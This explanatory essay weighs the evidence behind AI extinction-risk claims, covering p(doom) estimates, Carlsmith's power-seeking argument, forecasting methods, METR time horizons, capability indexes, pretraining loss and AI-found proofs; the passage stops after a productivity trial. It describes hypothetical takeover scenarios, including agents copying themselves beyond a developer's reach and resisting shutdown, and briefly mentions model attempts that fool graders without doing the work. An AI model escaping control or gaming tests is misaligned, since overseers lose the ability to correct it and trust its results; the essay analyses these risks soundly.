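# Is concern about AI risk based on evidence? What forecasts and measured progress show about advanced AI

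## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require people to think. The debate over AI risk is about whether AI could become capable enough to kill most or all of humanity, or to permanently take away human control over the future. The debate began on online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, have warned of catastrophe for years. Others who know the field well think the worry is badly mistaken.

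In late 2026, people who warn about AI and people who dismiss those warnings rarely address each other's claims. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He was responding to the public resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's, and later added that the risk from today's models is low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). In October the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called such talk a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else, and said the real objection is to the framing rather than the numbers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief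 AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

A single estimate of AI risk, such as "10%", combines several claims, and people who reject the estimate often reject different claims. It therefore can't be weighed directly against the objection that the risk is "a story".

### Four claims

Anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within a decade or so needs all of these to hold:

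1. AI will become much more capable than it is now. Tests of what models can do bear on this, along with reasons for thinking that improvement will continue or stall.
2. It will do so soon. Here the evidence is the measured speed of progress, and the record of people who have put dates on it before.
3. AI that capable would be dangerous. Experiments on present models and real incidents count, though only so far as their lessons carry over to stronger systems.
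4. People would fail to contain the danger. This turns on how well monitoring and shutdown work, on physical limits, and on how companies and governments have dealt with other hazards.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the claim about capability. In a passage quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that extends from animals through humans to machines. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that the argument needs no more than this. Alexander seems right about measurement. Pinker's point about experiments still stands, but it bears more on how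 fast a very capable system could get things done than on whether anyone will build one. A respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, said more bluntly that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts the claim about capability that Pinker doubts. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that superintelligent machines are "presumably" coming eventually. But he disputes the claims about timing and danger, as he does not expect such machines to try to take over any time soon and has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. He also insists that AI already does real harm.

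The optimists whom the Los Angeles Times describes mostly dispute the claim about containment. They say that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, which would give people a chance to stop it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for longer than most, are among the most pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. But they also think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it, so even they leave open whether the danger can be contained.

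The essay *The Three AI Pills* argues, roughly, that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future AI will be able to do. That fits Pinker but not Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but doubt that society will change as fast, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They therefore separate the question of how soon models will be able to do something from the question of how soon the world will change as a result. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) draws a similar line in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, where he notes that each part of the superintelligence view combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Someone can be right about the direction of change and still be wrong by decades about its speed.

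### What the words cover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers adjust these definitions to suit their purposes, and a date predicted for one milestone doesn't apply to the others.

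Some arguments that AI is dangerous don't depend on any of the three. The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) requires only systems that outperform the best humans at *some* tasks that confer power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would let them do.

The outcomes vary even more than the machines. Extinction means nobody is left. Forecasting panels ask about catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of living people dying within five years. With about eight billion people on Earth, that is more than 800 million deaths, and it could leave over seven billion survivors. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, so the permanent loss of human control could qualify even without mass death. *AI Survival Stories*, by the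 philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but not the case where AI systems hold political control and let people run their own private lives.

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. People often give the number without a date, so two people who both say "10%" may be describing different events over different periods.

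### One number, several risks

The risk implied by a probability depends on the period it covers. Bensinger and colleagues quote an older remark by Hinton that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In September 2026 Hinton said that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If the risk is spread evenly over time, 10% in 20 years is about 5% in ten, so the newer figure implies about twice the risk per decade.

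Forecast dates also change when people repeat them. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to September 2036, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article said "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a piece criticizing such numbers, said "by 2030". If the risk is again spread evenly, a 10% risk over the full ten years gives only about 4% by the end of 2030. Cappelen and colleagues estimate risk over a few thousand years, so their probabilities can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

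The other thing to ask is whether the speaker takes advanced AI for granted. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, and the chance of both is the product:

P(AGI and disaster) = P(AGI) × P(disaster, given AGI)

Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 20% if AGI arrives this decade, and another puts the overall risk at 10%. If both think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this decade, their estimates agree, because 50% of 20% is 10%. MIRI's warning is conditional. It describes what to expect if someone builds superintelligence with current methods, and by itself gives no probability that anyone will.

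Carlsmith's estimate shows the working. It runs through six premises, all dated to 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build the systems in question (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build them (80%);
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%);
- some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage;
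- this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;
- that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The first three probabilities multiply to about 21%. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, so the last three must multiply to roughly a quarter. Assuming the systems arrive, the 5% rises to nearly 8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

Carlsmith lists problems with multiplying guessed probabilities. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total too much. The conclusion could also come true in a way the premises leave out, so the product is a lower bound.

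Cappelen and colleagues describe four possible layers of protection against AI disaster: AI may prove too hard to build, humanity may ban it, its goals may turn out harmless, or people may manage to oversee it. Disaster requires every layer to fail, so differences in how reliable the layers are compound. If each layer has a 90% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.01%. At 50% it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is about 66%. They conclude that anyone who wants to call the risk negligible needs a great deal of confidence in the layers. That is reasonable, but the probabilities are assumed, and the range from 0.01% to 66% mostly shows that the calculation can't narrow down the risk without evidence about each layer.

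This is why Shendruk is partly right to complain that p(doom) "isn't backed by data". Axios reports that Hinton made a similar point to CNN, saying that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Carlsmith defends rough numbers on the grounds that they communicate better than "significant risk" and let other people see where they disagree. That defence works for a number given with a date, a definition and its reasoning, but a p(doom) without them is little better than saying the risk is significant.

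### Forecasts, scenarios and visions

Statements about future AI also differ in whether they can turn out wrong. For example, someone might say, "AI will escape human control." This is a vision, with no date, no probability and no event that would settle it, so nothing about the world in 2030 or 2050 could prove it wrong.

The same thought can be written as a scenario: "In 2029 a company hands its research to AI agents; by 2031 they have copied themselves to computers the company cannot find; by 2033 no government can switch them off." A scenario can fail at any step. If 2031 passes without any such copies, this one has failed, although its author can say that the general idea holds and only the timing was wrong. Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely, because the whole chain can't be more probable than its least likely step.

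The claim can also be written as a forecast that somebody can check: "There is a 10% chance that by 31 December 2036 an AI system will have run for 30 days on computers outside its developer's control, after the developer tried to shut it down."

Statements about AI risk are often precise in some respects and vague in others. Carlsmith gives a date and a probability but says the premises are too imprecise to be forecasts that a prediction market could use. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is for an unmistakable event with a rough date, but it covers any probability from just over 10% to near certainty.

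Reassurance and promises of abundance have to meet the same standard. Kapoor and colleagues mention AI company chiefs who predict a century's worth of progress within the next few years, and enthusiasts who say that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. These are visions until someone specifies what progress they mean and how to measure it. LeCun's "zero concerns" describes an attitude. Read as a probability, zero would be as extreme as the 100% that L'Express reports from the other end of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) partly meet this standard in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call their picture of slow, manageable change a vision and attach no probabilities to it, but they offer predictions meant to show whether AI is behaving as they expect.

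### Keeping score

When many people answer the same question, reports usually give the median, which has half the other answers above it and half below. If three people say 1%, 5% and 90%, the median is 5% and the average is 32%. The median doesn't show how far apart the answers are, and a single extreme answer can shift the average a lot.

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times use one when they point out that most predicted dooms, such as the Y2K bug and the population explosion, never came because people fixed the problems. But it is hard to decide which events are of the same kind as advanced AI. Some people who worry about AI compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds that comparison suggestive but "far from airtight",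 partly because chimpanzees played no part in designing humans. Neither comparison settles much, and historical records can't include human extinction, because people must have survived to read them.

Resolution is the settling of a question once the outcome is known. After it comes the score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

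Event does not happen: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
Event happens: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

A forecaster who said 1% instead would score 0.0001 if the event didn't happen and 0.98 if it did. If it doesn't happen, the two forecasters' scores barely differ, and the result doesn't show that the one who said 10% was wrong. Even over a hundred such questions, with the event happening in ten of them, the average scores are close, at 0.090 for the 10% forecaster and 0.098 for the 1% forecaster.

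There can be no such series for extinction. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, neither forecaster will look wrong. But people can score forecasts of the nearer events on which the four claims depend, such as how capable models are by a given year and whether they escape their developers' control.

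## How the pace of AI progress is measured

The usual way to measure AI progress is to give successive models the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring them. Scores on most benchmarks rise from very low to nearly perfect within a few years, and after that the test can't separate a good model from a better one. Researchers call this saturation. A harder test then replaces the old one, but the two sets of scores can't be compared, so nobody can draw a trend line across them. A top score also may not show that a model is useful. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark while still being useless for most tasks.

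Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2026 takes a scale long enough for both. The best-known one uses human working time.

### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a human.

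1. People do the tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.
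2. Models do the same tasks. There are about 230, and they range from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model tries each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then look for attempts that fooled the program without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

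The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and β for each model so as to make its actual passes and fails as likely as possible. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off. Rearranging gives the horizon for any success rate:

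horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% that comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. These horizons imply a β of roughly 0.6, so the formula predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the gap between the two horizons is so large, Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that such charts don't address reliability.

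METR responds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones would distort the result. It also says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is a good reply about how fast models are improving, but Marcus is right about what they can do now, because Opus 4.6 can't be relied on to finish a 12-hour job.

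People misread the measure in other ways too. The hours in a time horizon are how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. Doing many short tasks doesn't give a model a long horizon either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

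### From seconds to hours

GPT-2, the 2019 model at the start of METR's chart, could do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. The table lists some later models. The figures with intervals for GPT-4 through Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's early 2026 revision of its estimates. The Mythos Preview figure is the one Marcus discusses, and the rest come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

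| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
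| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 16 hours | |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because in March 2026 METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. That error is small compared with the growth from 30 seconds to 12 hours, a factor of more than 1,400 in about four years.

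Growth like this looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and METR sums it up as a doubling time. To turn a doubling time into yearly growth:

growth per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

METR found that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, which multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. (METR rounds the doubling time to "seven months", but a full seven months would give 3.3, so both numbers circulate.) Growth is much faster when measured from 2023. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, records METR's February 2026 doubling time for that period as 122.6 days, with an interval of about 100 to 149. A doubling every 123 days multiplies the horizon by about 7.8 each year, and the interval gives a range of about 5.5 to 13. After two years, a one-hour horizon would become 13 hours at the rate measured from 2019 and 61 hours at the rate measured from 2023.

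The early 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the measured pace of progress. METR added 73 tasks and dropped 15 that were confusing or easy to cheat on, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR didn't re-test the oldest models and reused their old estimates. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

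Fitting the trend line from 2024 onward gives a doubling every 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Anyone quoting METR can therefore get a figure anywhere from roughly 3.6-fold to 17-fold a year, depending on the start date they choose. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, estimated about 10-fold growth a year and predicted that the pace would fall back.

### Where the time horizon breaks down

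To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By spring 2026, it was running out of tasks that the strongest models failed. In May, METR warned on its time-horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, just as Mythos Preview reached that level. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

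METR reports an interval for each horizon, which it calculates by recomputing the horizon many times on random resamples of its tasks and the models' attempts. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, said that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

Alexander Barry of METR tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depends on decisions that another careful analyst might have made differently. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so a model could in principle have seen those in training. When Barry used only the private tasks, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

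The times humans take to complete tasks are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest entries in any noisy list tend to be overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though Barry says the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

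The oddest result is that better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which stretches it towards longer tasks. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon rose as expected, nearly doubling to just over two hours.

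These problems affect estimates of the level of AI ability more than estimates of its pace. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours rather than 12, the model was one doubling behind where the chart put it, or about four months at the recent rate. But the errors are largest for the newest models, which are the ones needed to detect a change of pace. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact, which was a fair conclusion from the time-horizon data alone.

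Another objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. METR makes them self-contained and clearly specified so that a program can score them, and most jobs aren't like that. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* discusses differences that METR itself had listed: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require economising on a scarce resource, and seldom penalise a mistake. Witkin also says the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone.

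In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined areas beyond software, such as self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, but the lengths differed greatly between areas. The measure can track the direction of change and still be a bad guide to what a model will do in an office. The human times are also for somebody new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be much faster.

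OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, as of October 2026, agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours on OpenAI's own work, well short of the 16 hours that Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tasks in May. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show METR's chart badly misleads people about present abilities. But OpenAI's figure was 23% in March, so performance on this messier work was rising quickly too.

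In November 2026 METR published a rebuilt version of its test, which includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where no program could check the answer. Models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

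### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, deals with saturation by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who answered different questions. The method gives every model an ability and every question or test a difficulty, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index that works this way and uses the ECI's scale:

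p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of a right answer, p, depends on the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b, and its discrimination a, or how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR bases difficulty on how long humans take, while this method estimates it from the models' own results.

A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose a is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on it, which puts its ability at 1. A middling model scores 95%, so its ability is 3. The middling model also scores 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. A new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is 4, three units above the old model's.

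The example also shows the effect of saturation. The new model would score 98% on the easy test, only three percentage points higher than the middling model, while the index puts them a full unit apart. To keep working, the index needs a steady supply of hard tests and some models that have taken both the old and the new tests.

The units are set by convention, as they are for IQ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. A score of 174 doesn't mean a model is 16% more capable than one that scores 150, and a ten-point gain at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain lower down.

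Epoch AI reported in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. An Epoch AI analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

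GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 15 months before Fable 5.2, and scored 150. At 14 points a year, the top score should have risen to about 168 by the time Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored 174, a rise of about 19 points a year, which puts it five or six months ahead of the trend. This comparison is rough because it assumes GPT-5 was exactly on the trend.

### Pretraining loss

Before a model learns to answer questions or write programs on request, its developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. This stage is pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

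loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. A perfect predictor of perfectly predictable text would score 0. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Measuring loss doesn't require questions or marking, and loss can't saturate the way a benchmark score does. But text has some randomness that no model can predict, which sets a floor on loss, and nobody knows how high that floor is. Close to it, loss would level off even if models kept improving.

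Companies have usually kept their models' losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model with which OpenAI began to get major new results in mathematics about 0.76.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates the rate of change by fitting two straight lines, joined at a break, to the 13 models that OpenAI had reported. The fit excludes one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

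"Seven times faster" correctly describes the lines, but progress during the slow period wasn't steady. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models still became far more capable over those years, through better training after the pretraining stage. The steep fall in 2026 followed this long stall in loss, so one natural reading is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only a small part to automation of the research.

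The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the line is an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can alter the loss without any change in skill. But the bend comes in 2026, well after that change, so the change can't easily explain it. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokens, so at least one other company's model can now be compared with OpenAI's on the same scale.

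Loss also leaves out a large part of how modern models improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the losses of four OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI:

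| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. At 14 points a year, that is more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-best score. Loss is therefore a poor way to rank finished models, though it is better for tracking one component of progress within a single company.

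### Proofs that nobody had

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was for most mathematicians the most famous open problem in the subject. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the release. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The volunteers who maintain Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version.

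This was the most celebrated of several such results within a few weeks. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that on 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open question about the shapes that spaces can have.

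A proof like this is a different kind of evidence from a test score. Benchmark questions have known answers, so a high score may partly reflect answers that leaked into the training text, or a developer training the model on similar questions. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before this one, so none could have leaked. The task was also a real one, because mathematicians had been trying to do exactly this for 167 years. The proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know.

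But METR can't put a proof on a trend line, because it has no way to time a person on a problem that no person has solved. There is no success rate either, because the failures go unreported. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before the major results began, and it hasn't said what share they solve now. The Riemann proof also had a human guide, although Alpöge has said that Claude was far ahead by the end. And mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each step. The proofs establish what AI can now achieve in one field, but they are weaker evidence of how broad its abilities are.

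The mathematics results show how suddenly an ability can appear. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A slight improvement may take a model from making no progress on an open problem to solving it, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump from outside. The results are therefore weak evidence that the underlying pace has changed, but much stronger evidence that a smooth trend can have abrupt consequences.

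### Is progress speeding up?

Time horizons, the ECI and the loss record all show large gains since 2022, and none shows progress levelling off by late 2026. Their agreement is some evidence of continued progress, but they measure overlapping skills. METR's tasks are mostly software, OpenAI measures its loss on code, and the tests behind capability indexes lean towards programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked hardest on those subjects, partly because a program can mark the answers and they can use those marks in reinforcement learning.

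There is good evidence that AI progress sped up once, in 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months. A line that changes partway predicted better than a single straight line on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It has little data from before 2024, and it may miss what reasoning models do best because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

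It is less clear whether progress has sped up again since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best-informed attempt to find out, since METR had access to unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. But the estimate relies on the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it properly. Four days after the assessment came out, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, whose 174 was above trend. That fits the estimate, but one high reading isn't enough to establish a new trend.

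In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a less dramatic explanation of the same data. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, and because OpenAI was in the lead, the whole frontier appeared to speed up. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. On this view, each company sped up once, probably for the same reason, and the frontier's pace has not doubled a second time. The argument seems strong for the public scores up to that point, but it doesn't explain the bend in OpenAI's loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect.

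That bend remains the most striking sign of a change in 2026, and METR has tried to explain why the capability indexes don't show it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a note of 5 December in which METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output. A model with weaker pretraining could then partly compensate by reasoning for longer, and the indexes would understate the underlying improvement. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less closely than its main reports.

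On present evidence, AI is improving faster than it was before 2024, at least in work that a computer can check. A further acceleration in 2026 is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one company's loss figures and another's unreleased models. For work that needs judgement, there is hardly any trend to examine yet. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects a trend to remain hard to establish.

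## Whether higher test scores mean more useful AI and faster AI research

A benchmark measures how well a model does on prepared tasks. At work, people also have to explain the task, check the result and fix mistakes, which can take more time than the model saves. A randomised trial directly tests whether AI saves time overall. People use AI on a randomly chosen share of their tasks, and researchers compare how long tasks take with and without it.

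### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers to work on mature open-source projects (software whose code is public) that they had known for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

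Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

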